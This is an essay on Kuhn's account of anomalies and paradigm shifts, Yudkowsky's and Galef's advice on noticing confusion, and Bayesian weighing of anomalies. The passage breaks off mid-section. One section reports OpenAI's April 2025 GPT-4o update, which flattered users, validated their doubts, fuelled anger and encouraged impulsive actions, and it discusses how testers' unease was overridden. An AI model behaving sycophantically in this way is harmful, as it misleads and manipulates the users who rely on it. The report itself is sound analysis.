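# Kuhn's anomalies, paradigm shifts and the habit of noticing confusion

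## What did Kuhn mean by an anomaly, and when does one lead to a paradigm shift?

In the philosophy of science, an anomaly is an observation that contradicts what a theory or belief led people to expect. The idea is famous mainly because of Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and then a philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists work for long periods within a shared framework, that some observations don't fit it, and that occasionally these anomalies accumulate until the community replaces the framework with another. The phrase "paradigm shift" goes back to this book.

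More recently, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Julia Galef, who write about how to reason well, have given similar-sounding advice to individuals. They suggest treating the feeling that something does not fit as evidence that a belief may be wrong. Galef cites Kuhn for the idea. Kuhn's theory is about scientific communities, so how far it can support a habit for individuals depends on what he claimed, and his claims are more qualified than the popular use of his vocabulary suggests.

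### The terms

A *paradigm*, in the broad sense, is what the members of a scientific community share: theories, methods, standards and model solutions. In a narrower sense, it is only the model solutions, such as the inclined plane and the pendulum, which physics students work through and then imitate on new problems. *Normal science* is research that solves puzzles within a paradigm without testing the paradigm itself. Kuhn compared this research to solving puzzles because he thought scientists treat most of their failures the way a person stuck on a crossword does, assuming that an answer exists and blaming the solver rather than the crossword.

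A *crisis* is a widespread loss of confidence that the paradigm can solve its own important puzzles. A *paradigm shift*, or scientific revolution, is the replacement of one paradigm by another. Kuhn allowed that a revolution could happen in a community of fewer than twenty-five people and that outsiders might never notice it.

### The fall of phlogiston

Kuhn's best worked example comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. Chemists thought that combustible materials contained a substance called phlogiston and released it as they burned. This made good sense of ordinary experience, such as wood losing weight in a fire.

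Metals were a difficulty because some of them gain weight when roasted. Kuhn points out that this had long been known. A few Islamic chemists knew it, and in the seventeenth century several investigators inferred that a roasted metal takes something up from the air. Most chemists saw no need for that conclusion, since a chemical reaction that could change a body's colour, texture and volume might also change its weight. Not everyone took weight to measure the quantity of matter, either, and the gain remained a curiosity for a long time.

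Weight gain had seemed harmless in 1650, but it became a serious puzzle as chemistry changed. Chemists began to use the balance as a standard tool and learned to trap the gases that reactions gave off, so they found more and more cases of weight gain. Meanwhile, the gradual spread of Newton's theory of gravity persuaded them that more weight must mean more matter.

Even so, chemists kept the phlogiston theory and adjusted it. They suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, so that a metal became heavier by losing it, or that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left. Work on gases created a separate problem for the theory. In 1756 Joseph Black had shown that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) was always distinct from ordinary air, and chemists then found one new gas after another, which they struggled to describe consistently in terms of phlogiston. By the early 1770s, Kuhn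 writes, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases. He regards this increase in versions as a typical symptom of crisis. Each adjustment may be reasonable on its own, but after enough of them scientists in the field no longer agree on what the theory is.

In 1774 the English minister and chemist Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury and collected the gas that came off. He first took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775, after more tests, he decided that it was common air containing less phlogiston than usual. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier also made the gas and at first misidentified it too, reporting in 1775 that it was "air itself entire without alteration", only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, but Priestley never accepted this.

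Oxygen was slow to be recognized partly because chemists relied on a routine test and assumed, without realizing it, that no gas could behave as oxygen does. Priestley and Lavoisier both mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Ordinary air left about one volume, and experience had taught chemists that any other gas would leave more. The new gas also left about one volume, so both men classed it as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained.

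Kuhn thinks Lavoisier got further than Priestley because he was already suspicious of the existing theory. In 1772, before he had any part in the discovery of oxygen, Lavoisier left a sealed note with the French Academy recording his belief that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. He was therefore ready to recognize the gas as the substance that combustion takes out of the air, while Priestley considered the puzzle solved. From 1777 Lavoisier published a new theory in which burning is combination with oxygen. In this theory, the weight that a metal gains is the weight of the oxygen, so chemists would expect what had been an anomaly. Kuhn thinks a discovery ends when the community has adjusted its theory enough to expect the anomalous result.

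Lavoisier's winning theory also had errors. He believed to the end of his life that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" and that oxygen gas contained caloric, a supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the first idea until after 1810, and the second survived until the 1860s.

### Why commitment helps

One might think that scientists with fewer commitments would notice more anomalies. Kuhn argued for the opposite. A researcher can see that something has gone wrong only by knowing precisely what should have happened, and it takes a paradigm to supply that precision, along with the motive to build instruments that can measure the difference. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 because a screen in his laboratory glowed when, on everything he knew about his apparatus, it should have stayed dark. To a visitor it would have been a glowing screen. (Knowledge alone was not enough, since at least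 one other investigator had seen the glow and made nothing of it.)

Expectation also hides anomalies, as happened with the nitric oxide test. Kuhn compared scientists' slowness to see anomalies with an experiment in which people misread trick playing cards. But he thought scientists' reluctance to give up a paradigm was also useful, because it keeps them from chasing every stray result. The anomalies that eventually change their minds have therefore survived determined attempts to explain them away.

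### When an anomaly becomes a crisis

Most anomalies lead nowhere near a revolution. Every paradigm has some misfit with nature at all times, and researchers resolve most of the misfits by ordinary work or set them aside, often rightly. Kuhn doubted that any general rule picks out the ones that matter, but he described several circumstances that can make an anomaly pressing:

- It contradicts an explicit and basic principle of the paradigm. Nineteenth-century physicists met this when they failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light.
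- It blocks an application that people badly want. Errors in Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy got in the way of calendar reform.
- Progress elsewhere in the field turns a nuisance into a central problem, as happened with the weight of roasted metals.
- Good people have worked on it for a very long time without success.

Usually several of these combine. More of the field's leading researchers then turn to the problem, their partial solutions diverge, and the rules for what counts as acceptable work become less clear.

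According to Kuhn, a crisis can end in three ways. Sometimes normal science solves the problem after all, even though some scientists had despaired and expected the paradigm to fall. Sometimes the problem defeats even radical approaches, and scientists label it and leave it for a later generation with better tools. Sometimes a new candidate for paradigm appears, and scientists fight over whether to accept it. Only this last ending can produce a paradigm shift, so even a full crisis doesn't guarantee that the old theory is wrong. Kuhn rewrote the passage describing these endings for the second edition of 1970, after deciding that the original contained an error.

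### No rejection without an alternative

Kuhn held that scientists reject a paradigm only when they have another to replace it. If a paradigm fits the facts badly, they may lose faith in it and look for alternatives, but they don't abandon it for that reason alone. They always compare both paradigms with nature and with each other before deciding. Chemists who knew that metals gain weight when roasted kept using the phlogiston theory until Lavoisier gave them a different one.

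Kuhn also argued that an alternative to the accepted theory gets little attention unless the field is in crisis. Aristarchus proposed a sun-centred astronomy in the third century BC, when the earth-centred view had no problems that his proposal might have solved. In the seventeenth century, John Mayow, Robert Hooke and Jean Rey suggested that burning bodies absorb something from the air, more than a hundred years before Lavoisier, and other chemists largely ignored them.

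Kuhn's reason for the rule is that research needs a paradigm to supply its problems and methods, so a person who drops one without adopting another has stopped doing science. Part of the claim is therefore true by definition, and history cannot supply a counterexample to that part, because anyone who abandons a failed theory without a replacement no longer counts as a scientist. Kuhn half conceded this when he wrote that such generalizations may come to look like tautologies to people who accept his view. The substantive part of the claim is that working scientists keep using a damaged theory while they have no other, though they can *believe* it less in the meantime.

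### Popper, Shapere and Masterman

Kuhn's view contrasts most sharply with that of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by refuting theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Popper's philosophy requires scientists to reject a theory because of a single reproducible anomaly. Kuhn replied to Popper at a London colloquium in 1965, in a paper printed in the proceedings, Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He said that scientists constantly test their own guesses about how to solve a puzzle, while current theory supplies the rules for solving it. When a guess fails, colleagues think less of the scientist who made it. Popper's favourite examples included Lavoisier's experiments on roasting and the 1919 eclipse expedition that tested Einstein's general relativity. Kuhn said that these were real tests of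 theory but rare ones, which happened because a field was already in crisis or a rival theory already existed.

Kuhn seems to describe what scientists do more accurately than Popper. His other argument is even stronger. If every theory always faces counterexamples, rejecting every theory that faces them would leave none. But Popper was also saying how scientists *ought* to treat their theories, and a record of how they have behaved doesn't settle that. Kuhn replied that scientific methods have been through a long selection for success, so what scientists do is some evidence of what they should do. He added an argument about risk. If everyone in a community treated each anomaly as the start of a crisis, science would stop, and if no one ever did, there would be few or no revolutions, so a community does best when its members react differently. This is a good argument for variety in a group,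 but it doesn't tell a particular chemist in 1772 how to react to an anomaly.

Dudley Shapere, an American philosopher, reviewed Kuhn's book in 1964 and argued that it implied relativism. If each paradigm brings its own standards and no neutral procedure decides between paradigms, it is hard to see how the later one is better. Kuhn did say that no algorithm settles the choice, but he denied that this makes it arbitrary. Scientists on both sides care about accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and they can disagree about how to weigh these without either side making a mistake. In the postscript to the second edition, Kuhn went further and called himself "a convinced believer in scientific progress". He said an outsider could tell which of two theories from the same line of descent came later by its more accurate predictions and the number of problems it solves.

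Kuhn would not say that later theories come closer to the truth. He thought that in some important respects Einstein's general relativity is nearer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's, and he could find no consistent direction in what successive theories take the world to be made of. His reply therefore answers the charge that anything goes, but it doesn't answer a good part of Shapere's worry. Philosophers who believe that science does approach the truth respond, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a word such as "mass" can have different meanings in two theories and still refer to the same thing, so one theory can describe that thing more accurately than the other. Anyone who wants to use anomalies to reach truer beliefs, rather than more useful ones, needs an answer of this kind.

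Margaret Masterman, a British philosopher sympathetic to Kuhn's project, had a simpler complaint. She indexed his uses of "paradigm" and found at least twenty-two different ones. Kuhn accepted the point, and in the postscript he blamed most of the variety on loose writing. He separated the two senses given above, proposing "disciplinary matrix" for everything the community shares and "exemplars" for the model solutions. This repaired the definition but left a practical difficulty. Stephen Toulmin, another British philosopher, argued in the 1970 volume that scientists revise their basic ideas far more often, and less dramatically, than Kuhn's picture of rare revolutions allows. Kuhn could say that such revisions leave the paradigm itself untouched, but he would then need a clear line between the paradigm and everything else in the science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,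 it is doubtful that he ever drew one in detail.

### Do crises come before revolutions?

Kuhn chose his own examples, and critics wondered whether the sequence would hold up in cases he had not picked. The most organised attempt to find out began with Laudan and colleagues (1986), in *Scientific Change*. They went through the writings of Kuhn and his main rivals and broke them into short, separate claims, each with page references. To make the claims comparable they replaced "paradigm" and its competitors with one neutral term, "guiding assumptions". Several of the claims they took from Kuhn bear directly on anomalies:

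- When guiding assumptions run into difficulties, scientists blame their own skill, and they are prepared to leave the difficulties unresolved for years.
- Scientists never reject a set of guiding assumptions unless an alternative is available.
- New guiding assumptions appear only after the adequacy of the old ones has come into question.
- Scientists usually switch within a decade or so of recognising acute difficulties.

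Historians and philosophers then checked some items on the list against episodes in the physical sciences. Donovan, Laudan and Laudan (1988) published the results in *Scrutinizing Science*, with case studies that range from Galileo's Copernicanism and Newton's rejection of the mechanical ether to twentieth-century chemistry.

The editors concluded that large shared frameworks exist in the physical sciences and matter, which supports the foundation of Kuhn's account. They found no basis for the idea that anomalies are insignificant. This seems to count against his picture of normal science, in which researchers set aside most anomalies, but it is consistent with the importance he gave to anomalies in a crisis.

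Perry (2022), in notes on the book's first chapter, lists several worries about the project. All the cases come from the physical sciences, and a single author judged each one. The philosopher Thomas Nickles objected early on that useful methods in science nearly always depend on their context, so searching for general laws of scientific change may be a mistake from the start. Also, when a claim failed in some episode, the method did not specify how much of Kuhn's theory failed with it.

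Some of the strongest evidence on timing is in Kuhn's own book. Lavoisier deposited his sealed note less than a year after the first thorough study of weight and phlogiston, and before Priestley's publications had shown how much trouble the theory had with gases. Thomas Young likewise published his first accounts of the wave theory of light when the crisis in optics was barely noticeable. Kuhn reports both facts and says that in such cases a minor breakdown was enough to set one person thinking. That is much weaker than a community-wide loss of confidence, and Lavoisier's case is the one that best illustrates Kuhn's sequence.

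The discovery of the structure of DNA transformed molecular biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, yet it came out of ordinary research, without a build-up of anomalies. Biologists could see at once from the double helix how genetic information might be copied, and that opened up decades of new work. A defender of Kuhn can reply that the discovery overthrew no earlier paradigm and so was not a revolution in his sense. Kuhn's sequence then survives, but it covers fewer cases. Another entry in the encyclopedia, *Scientific Revolutions*, describes it as controversial whether any strictly Kuhnian revolution has ever taken place, and even what one would be.

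Kuhn softened his position on crises in the postscript. He wrote that they need not be an absolute prerequisite to revolutions, only "the usual prelude", and that a crisis may begin outside the community that experiences it, for instance when a new instrument arrives from another specialty. He still thought that revolutions seldom start without a crisis, but he offered no count to support this.

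## What does it mean to notice confusion, and how does the habit relate to Kuhn?

*Noticing confusion* is the habit of treating the feeling that an explanation is forced as a sign that a belief or a report is false. Before a scientific community can lose confidence in a paradigm, someone has to notice that a result is odd. Yudkowsky and Galef write about this earlier step, mostly in people who are not doing science.

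### The chest-pain story

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationality blog LessWrong, explained the habit with a story about his own mistake. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), he describes an exchange in an internet chatroom, which he warns he may not remember precisely. Someone asked for medical advice for a friend who had felt sudden chest pains and called an ambulance. The paramedics told the friend it was nothing and left, but now the pains were getting worse.

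Yudkowsky was puzzled that the crew in the story drove away from a man with chest pains. He had read that ambulance crews in New York always took homeless callers to hospital, even those who had called many times and only wanted somewhere warm, because the ambulance company could otherwise face an expensive lawsuit.

He then found a way to fit the story to what he already believed. Doctors had often stayed calm about symptoms that alarmed him, and they had always been right, including once about his own chest pain, which came from a muscle. So he told the chatroom that if the paramedics thought it was nothing, it must be nothing. The explanation still felt "a little forced", but he accepted it. Later the man came back and said that his friend had made the story up.

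One of two lessons Yudkowsky draws from this is that a model is useful for what it rules out. His beliefs about ambulances were useful because they implied that crews do not leave such patients behind. Once he stretched them to explain a crew that did, they fit almost anything a crew might do, and he could no longer learn much from them. He describes the skill he lacked as being "more confused by fiction than by reality".

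The other lesson is that if a report has to be forced to fit a model, either the report or the model is false. Yudkowsky had all the information he needed and even felt that something was off, but he made the mistake of ignoring the feeling. He suggests this mistake is easy to make because people believe what they hear by default and have to work to disbelieve it, and he cites psychology experiments from 1993 in support.

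A forced fit can also mean that a relevant fact is missing, even if neither the model nor the report is false. Readers who commented on the essay pointed out that the friend might have sent the ambulance away himself and not mentioned it, or that the crew might have had a more urgent call. In either case, the report would be true but incomplete, and Yudkowsky's general view of ambulances could still be right.

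Good advice did not depend on solving the mystery either. As one commenter noted, a man with worsening chest pains should go to an emergency room, whatever the paramedics said. If the story had been true, Yudkowsky's forced explanation could have been dangerous, and he could easily have asked a question or answered cautiously instead.

### Galef's advice

Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) contrasts "soldier mindset", in which people defend what they already believe or want to believe, with "scout mindset", in which they try to find out what is true, as a scout tries to draw an accurate map. Chapter 11, "Lean In to Confusion", applies this to anomalies. According to a *Book Review* on The Motte, an online discussion forum, Galef urges readers to treat details that don't fit their theories as puzzles rather than dismiss them. When other people behave strangely, for example, she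 suggests asking why their behaviour might be rational before judging them irrational.

Galef's example of what to avoid is Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States. During the Second World War, Warren believed that Japanese Americans were planning sabotage and that the government should intern them. When someone pointed out that there had been no sabotage, he replied that this frightened him even more, because it meant the attack would come as a surprise. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Learning to Think Like a Scout*, an interview about the book, Galef calls him the governor of California, but he was the state's attorney general when he made the argument in early 1942 and became governor in January 1943.

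Warren's reasoning fails in the way Yudkowsky warns about. If both sabotage and its absence would have confirmed the plot, his theory ruled nothing out. A patient conspiracy might well stay quiet for a time, but quiet was even more likely if there was no conspiracy, so it should have made him less worried, if only slightly.

In a more hopeful case from the chapter, a woman joined a multi-level marketing company, a business whose sellers earn money partly by recruiting other sellers. She began to notice that its promises and success stories did not match what she saw. She left after noticing enough of these discrepancies, though no single one made her leave. Galef compares this to Kuhn's paradigm shifts. She says a single observation can occasionally overturn someone's view of the world, but the change more often comes after many puzzling observations have accumulated.

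In the interview, she recommends leaning in to confusion, which means taking a special interest in whatever doesn't fit a theory, without necessarily giving up the theory. Sometimes the misfits lead to a small revision, and sometimes they accumulate until a person's outlook changes substantially. Neither can happen unless the person notices the misfits and admits that they exist.

Galef learned a good deal from Yudkowsky, so her agreement with him is not independent support for the idea. On the podcast Two Pages with MBS (2021), she read a passage from his collected essays that she said had set her on course to write her own book. In that passage, Yudkowsky also softens the stark choice in the chest-pain essay by saying that a model which predicts only probabilities can "take a hit or two" and survive, provided that the hits do not keep coming. A coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time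 will still land tails about once in twenty tosses, so an occasional tails should not be confusing.

### Where Kuhn differs

All three authors object to people explaining an anomaly away so smoothly that they forget it was there. Otherwise, their views are less similar than Galef's citation suggests.

Galef and Kuhn use the word "puzzle" in nearly opposite ways. For Kuhn, a puzzle in normal science is a problem to solve within the paradigm. Galef wants people to make an everyday habit of treating observations that don't fit their theories as clues to a new one, which Kuhn's scientists do mainly in a crisis.

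One reasonable defence of Galef is that most everyday beliefs lack the track record that justifies scientists' loyalty to a paradigm. A chemist in 1750 could expect the phlogiston theory to explain one more difficult result because it had already explained many. A new recruit to a marketing company has little evidence beyond the company's promises, so it makes sense for the recruit to give up sooner.

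Kuhn's argument for a mix of reactions to an anomaly also applies only to communities, since one person can't both defend a theory and abandon it. But a person can keep using a belief while holding it with less confidence.

An apparent anomaly may also not be real, and the event that confused Yudkowsky never happened. False reports play a small part in Kuhn's account of crises, since any chemist with a furnace and a balance could check that roasted metals gain weight, but nobody in the chatroom could check the story about the ambulance. An individual who hears something surprising, often second-hand, should therefore suspect the report much more often than a scientific community suspects a well-established result. Galef's advice needs this qualification, because if Yudkowsky had leaned in to his confusion by searching for a new theory of ambulance crews, he would have damaged a good model.

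Galef and Kuhn seem to conflict most sharply over what to do when no better theory is available. Galef is content to leave a misfit unexplained while more evidence comes in. Kuhn's scientists do this too, but they do not drop a paradigm without a replacement. A person outside science can drop a belief without replacing it. The woman in Galef's example could leave once she concluded that the company's story was false, without first finding a new theory of commerce. Kuhn's rule depends on what research requires, so it gives an individual no reason to keep a bad belief until a replacement arrives. His history also gives limited support to the idea that misfits alone can change a mind, since the chemists who gave up phlogiston had Lavoisier's theory to move to.

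### Anomalies that nobody feels

Yudkowsky at least felt that his explanation was forced. Many anomalies produce no such feeling. The evidence is the playing-card experiment that Kuhn used as a model of scientific discovery.

In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) tested 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. They showed each student five playing cards, one at a time. Between one and four of the five were trick cards with the colour reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second. After every flash the student reported what they had seen, and the experimenters moved on to the next card once the student had named the card correctly twice in a row.

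Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 milliseconds to recognise a trick card. They had identified all the normal cards by 350 milliseconds, but even at a full second they still failed to identify about a tenth of the trick ones.

At some point, 27 of the 28 students mistook a trick card for an ordinary one, often with considerable confidence. A student shown a red six of spades might report the six of spades or the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students saw at least one red trick card in a compromise colour, such as purple or rusty black, or as a black card under red light.

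Sixteen students became confused at some stage. One of them, after a flash of 300 milliseconds, was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Some reported a "sense of wrongness" before they could say what was wrong, which is very close to the feeling Yudkowsky wants people to heed. This feeling often made students give up their first guess, but it didn't always lead them to the right answer. Six students decided that the symbols were the wrong way up. This was a real clue, because the hearts they took for spades do point the other way. Four of the six went on to identify the card.

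Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving what they do not expect, but that interpretation is in some doubt. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one later attempt, by Horner and Tung in 2011. The entry describes the result as mixed and quotes the researchers as saying that their findings do not fit with resistance to incongruity. Expectation may just fill in what a brief glimpse leaves out. For noticing confusion, the cause of the mistake matters less than the student's confidence in it. A student who clearly sees an ordinary six of spades has no strained feeling to notice, so advice to attend to that feeling doesn't help.

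Galef gives an everyday example in the interview. The science journalist Bethany Brookshire wrote on Twitter that male scientists tended to address her as "Ms" in their emails and female scientists as "Dr". The post became popular, and it began to trouble her that she had never checked. When she counted, she found no significant pattern, and the slight difference ran the other way. The emails that contradicted her belief had been in her inbox all along, but they hadn't confused her.

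### The doubts of OpenAI's testers

People can also notice that something is off and then dismiss it because other evidence looks better. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

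Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests, tries the model on a small number of users and has experienced staff talk to it at length in what it calls "vibe checks". The automated tests of the update looked good and the trial users seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

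OpenAI trusted its numbers over an unease that nobody could fully explain, and finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday the company began to restore the old version. It called the launch "the wrong call" and said the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements.

Yudkowsky's point about what a model rules out helps explain why the numbers were misleading. People often like flattery, so trial users could be expected to approve of the update whether it was better or merely more agreeable, and their approval could not settle which it was. The training had a related flaw, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

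Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and user trials over the vibe checks, though that is easy to say in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that models often feel odd during development, that it can be very hard to identify why, and that relying on such judgments feels risky. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. If this happened with most updates, the company had some excuse for launching. It has since promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good, and how well that works will also depend on how often such concerns are false alarms.

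### Does the advice work?

The missing number is a problem for the whole idea. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that people remember the times they ignored a feeling that proved right, and forget the many times such a feeling was wrong. Some people always expect the worst, and their occasional successes strengthen their trust in their intuition more than their failures weaken it. The objection applies to both Yudkowsky's story and OpenAI's, since each was worth telling only because the unease proved justified.

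In the same comment thread, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky describes a false alarm. A friend saw a strange blur with bright floating objects, then developed a massive headache. She drew the objects as half-circles with their left sides missing, which reminded him of brain damage from a stroke. Her insurer's advice line told her to see a doctor in the next day or two. He thought this was absurdly slow, so they went to an emergency room, where the nurse was not alarmed either and the problem turned out to be a migraine. He had studied neurology and knew about rare and dangerous conditions, but he did not know the ones doctors see every day.

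His confusion was in one sense accurate, because the nurse's calm did conflict with his model, but he suspected the medical staff when he should have suspected the model. Being more confused by fiction than by reality is a strength only in someone whose beliefs about the subject are fairly good. A person who knows little about medicine will find plenty of true things confusing, and can't tell from the feeling alone where the error is.

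Galef's evidence has a similar weakness. The *Book Review* on The Motte is favourable overall, but criticises her for arguing almost entirely through anecdotes and not discussing survivorship bias. The reviewer's example is a shipwrecked sailor whom Galef praises for thinking clearly during a long drift across the Atlantic. Others may have thought just as clearly and drowned. The story of the woman who left the marketing company has the same problem. To know whether leaning in to confusion helps, one would also need to hear from people who left a good job or gave up a sound theory because they noticed small things that did not fit.

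Kuhn worried that scientists who took every misfit seriously would never get anything done, and the same worry applies to anyone who tries to notice confusion. Galef accepts that people don't have time to question everything. She replies in the interview that they can act on their best guess, treat it as "the provisional truth" and re-evaluate if new evidence comes in. This is a good answer to the fear of paralysis, but it doesn't help a busy person, who has to ignore most misfits, decide which ones deserve attention. The chest-pain case suggests one rough test, which is to pursue a misfit when a mistake would do serious harm and checking is easy.

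Galef claims only that most people would be better off with somewhat more scout mindset than they have by default. Her first draft treated it as always better than soldier mindset, but she decided that she could not defend this. Anecdotes can make her current claim plausible, but they can't show how much more scout mindset would be too much.

It is also unclear how well people can learn the habit. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that Galef co-founded, taught techniques for noticing confusion at its workshops. In a 2013 message to its followers, it admitted that it is "hard to train well-calibrated confusion", meaning confusion that arises when something is wrong and not otherwise. It offered a checklist of habits and invited readers to send their own stories, but reported no measurements. Scott Alexander, reviewing Galef's book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, says the organisation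 ran dozens of workshops over about a decade. In his reading, Galef learned from them that telling people to avoid confirmation bias does not work, even with clear explanations and many examples, which is why so much of her book is about emotions and identity.

More encouragingly, students in the card experiment recognised trick cards faster once they had seen one. Those whose first card was a trick card took 360 milliseconds to recognise it. The time fell to 230 milliseconds after one earlier trick card and to 84 after two or three. Bruner and Postman could not fully separate this effect from general practice with the device, but practice on normal cards alone brought no improvement, so the students had probably learned to expect tricks. However, they learned to expect one particular trick within a single session, and people outside a laboratory seldom know in advance what kind of misfit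 to look for.

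## How much should an anomaly change a belief?

Yudkowsky and Galef can be right to advise treating each misfit as a clue even if Kuhn is right to worry about wasted effort, because slightly lowering confidence in a belief takes almost no effort, while finding out what went wrong can take years. To act on either view, a person needs to know roughly how much an anomaly should lower their confidence in a belief. Probability theory gives a partial answer.

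### Three anomalies that physicists left alone

Kuhn gives three examples of patience with anomalies in *The Response to Crisis*, a chapter of his 1962 book, all from Newton's physics. One was the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, which slowly moves round. For sixty years after Newton's original calculation, his theory predicted only half the motion that astronomers observed. Some people suggested changing the law of gravity, but nobody took the idea very seriously. In 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics and that the law could stand.

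Newton's physics also gave the wrong speed for sound. Newton had not allowed for the way air warms when a sound wave compresses it. Experiments on heat, done for a different purpose, eventually removed the discrepancy.

Explaining Mercury's orbit did require a new theory. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein's general relativity accounted for it in 1915. But Kuhn says that this discrepancy did not help create the crisis that led to relativity.

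The size of the discrepancy didn't show which of these anomalies mattered. The prediction for the perigee was out by a factor of two, even though the theory was sound. The anomaly that did result from a fault in the theory was Mercury's, where the prediction was out by only about 43 seconds of arc per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree.

### Duhem's problem

To predict the motion of the perigee from Newton's law of gravity, astronomers also had to assume that their calculation was correct, that they had included every force that mattered and that their observations were accurate. Newton's law is the core theory, and the other claims are auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, at least one of the claims behind it must be false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. In the chest-pain story, the auxiliary assumption was that the report was true.

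Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In a passage that the philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996) quotes in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Duhem adds that a physicist who blames one claim implicitly trusts all the others, so blaming that claim is only as justified as trusting the rest.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption can look like an excuse even when it is correct. Copernicus held that the earth moves round the sun. If so, the stars should appear to shift during the year, but astronomers could see no shift. Copernicans replied that the stars must be too far away for the shift to be visible. They were right, but at the time they had little independent reason to think so. Wesley Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, argues that until Newton the best available theory was a compromise by the Danish astronomer Tycho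 Brahe, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a motionless earth.

Scott Alexander's review of Kuhn's *Structure* describes a case where the excuse was easier to accept. The flat-earther Samuel Rowbotham looked along a straight canal through a telescope and saw distant flags that the earth's curve should have hidden. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace replied that the air had bent the light. Scientists already knew that air bends light, so Wallace did not have to invent the effect to defend the claim that the earth is round.

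### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Salmon illustrates it with a factory that makes 6,000 can openers a day. A new machine makes 5,000 of them, of which 1 percent are defective, and an old machine makes 1,000, of which 3 percent are defective. If someone picks a can opener at random, the probability that it came from the new machine is 5/6. Suppose they then find that it is defective. The new machine makes 50 defective can openers a day and the old one makes 30, so the probability falls to 50/80, or 5/8. The defect is evidence against the new machine, but the new machine remains the more likely source because it makes so many more can openers.

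For a theory T and evidence E, the rule is:

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) ÷ [P(T) × P(E | T) + P(not-T) × P(E | not-T)]

P(T) is the probability of the theory before the evidence arrives, and P(T | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | T) is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, and P(E | not-T) is the probability of the evidence if the theory is false.

The same rule can divide the blame for an anomaly. As an illustration, say a core theory has a probability of 0.9 and an independent auxiliary assumption has a probability of 0.6. The anomaly cannot happen if both are true, and it has a probability of 0.05 otherwise.

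| Core theory | Auxiliary | Probability before | Probability of the anomaly | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.023. The core theory's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.78. The auxiliary's falls much further, from 0.60 to 0.13, because it started out less probable. Any other nonzero number would give the same result as 0.05, as long as it was the same in all three rows.

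### When anomalies add up

Suppose two more anomalies appear, each depending on its own auxiliary, also with a probability of 0.6. If the core theory is true, each anomaly requires its auxiliary to be false, which has a probability of 0.4, whereas no such coincidence is needed if the core theory is false. Each anomaly is therefore 0.4 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.4. The odds start at 9 to 1 and fall to 3.6 to 1, then 1.44 to 1, then 0.58 to 1. The probability of the core theory falls from 0.90 to 0.78, then 0.59, then 0.37.

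If all three anomalies instead depend on one shared auxiliary assumption, such as the accuracy of a single thermometer, the probability of the core theory falls to 0.78 after the first anomaly and stays there. A faulty thermometer would explain all three strange readings, so the second and third add nothing to the case against the theory.

Anomalies therefore add up as evidence only when their innocent explanations are independent. Ten odd stories from one unreliable friend may be little more evidence than one, because the friend's unreliability could explain them all. A recruit to a marketing company has a much better reason to doubt the company if they have to blame bad luck for poor sales, exaggeration for a false success story and a clerical error for a missing payment.

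Successful predictions should also restore some confidence. With the numbers above, each success with its own auxiliary multiplies the odds on the core theory by about 1.03, so about thirty successes make up for one anomaly. Someone who records anomalies but not successes will eventually reject almost any theory.

### What if the theory is false?

The weak point of the calculation is the probability of the anomaly if the core theory is false. A theory can be false in endless ways, and the example simply assumed 0.05 for all of them. If everything else stays the same and only this number changes, the core theory can end up almost anywhere:

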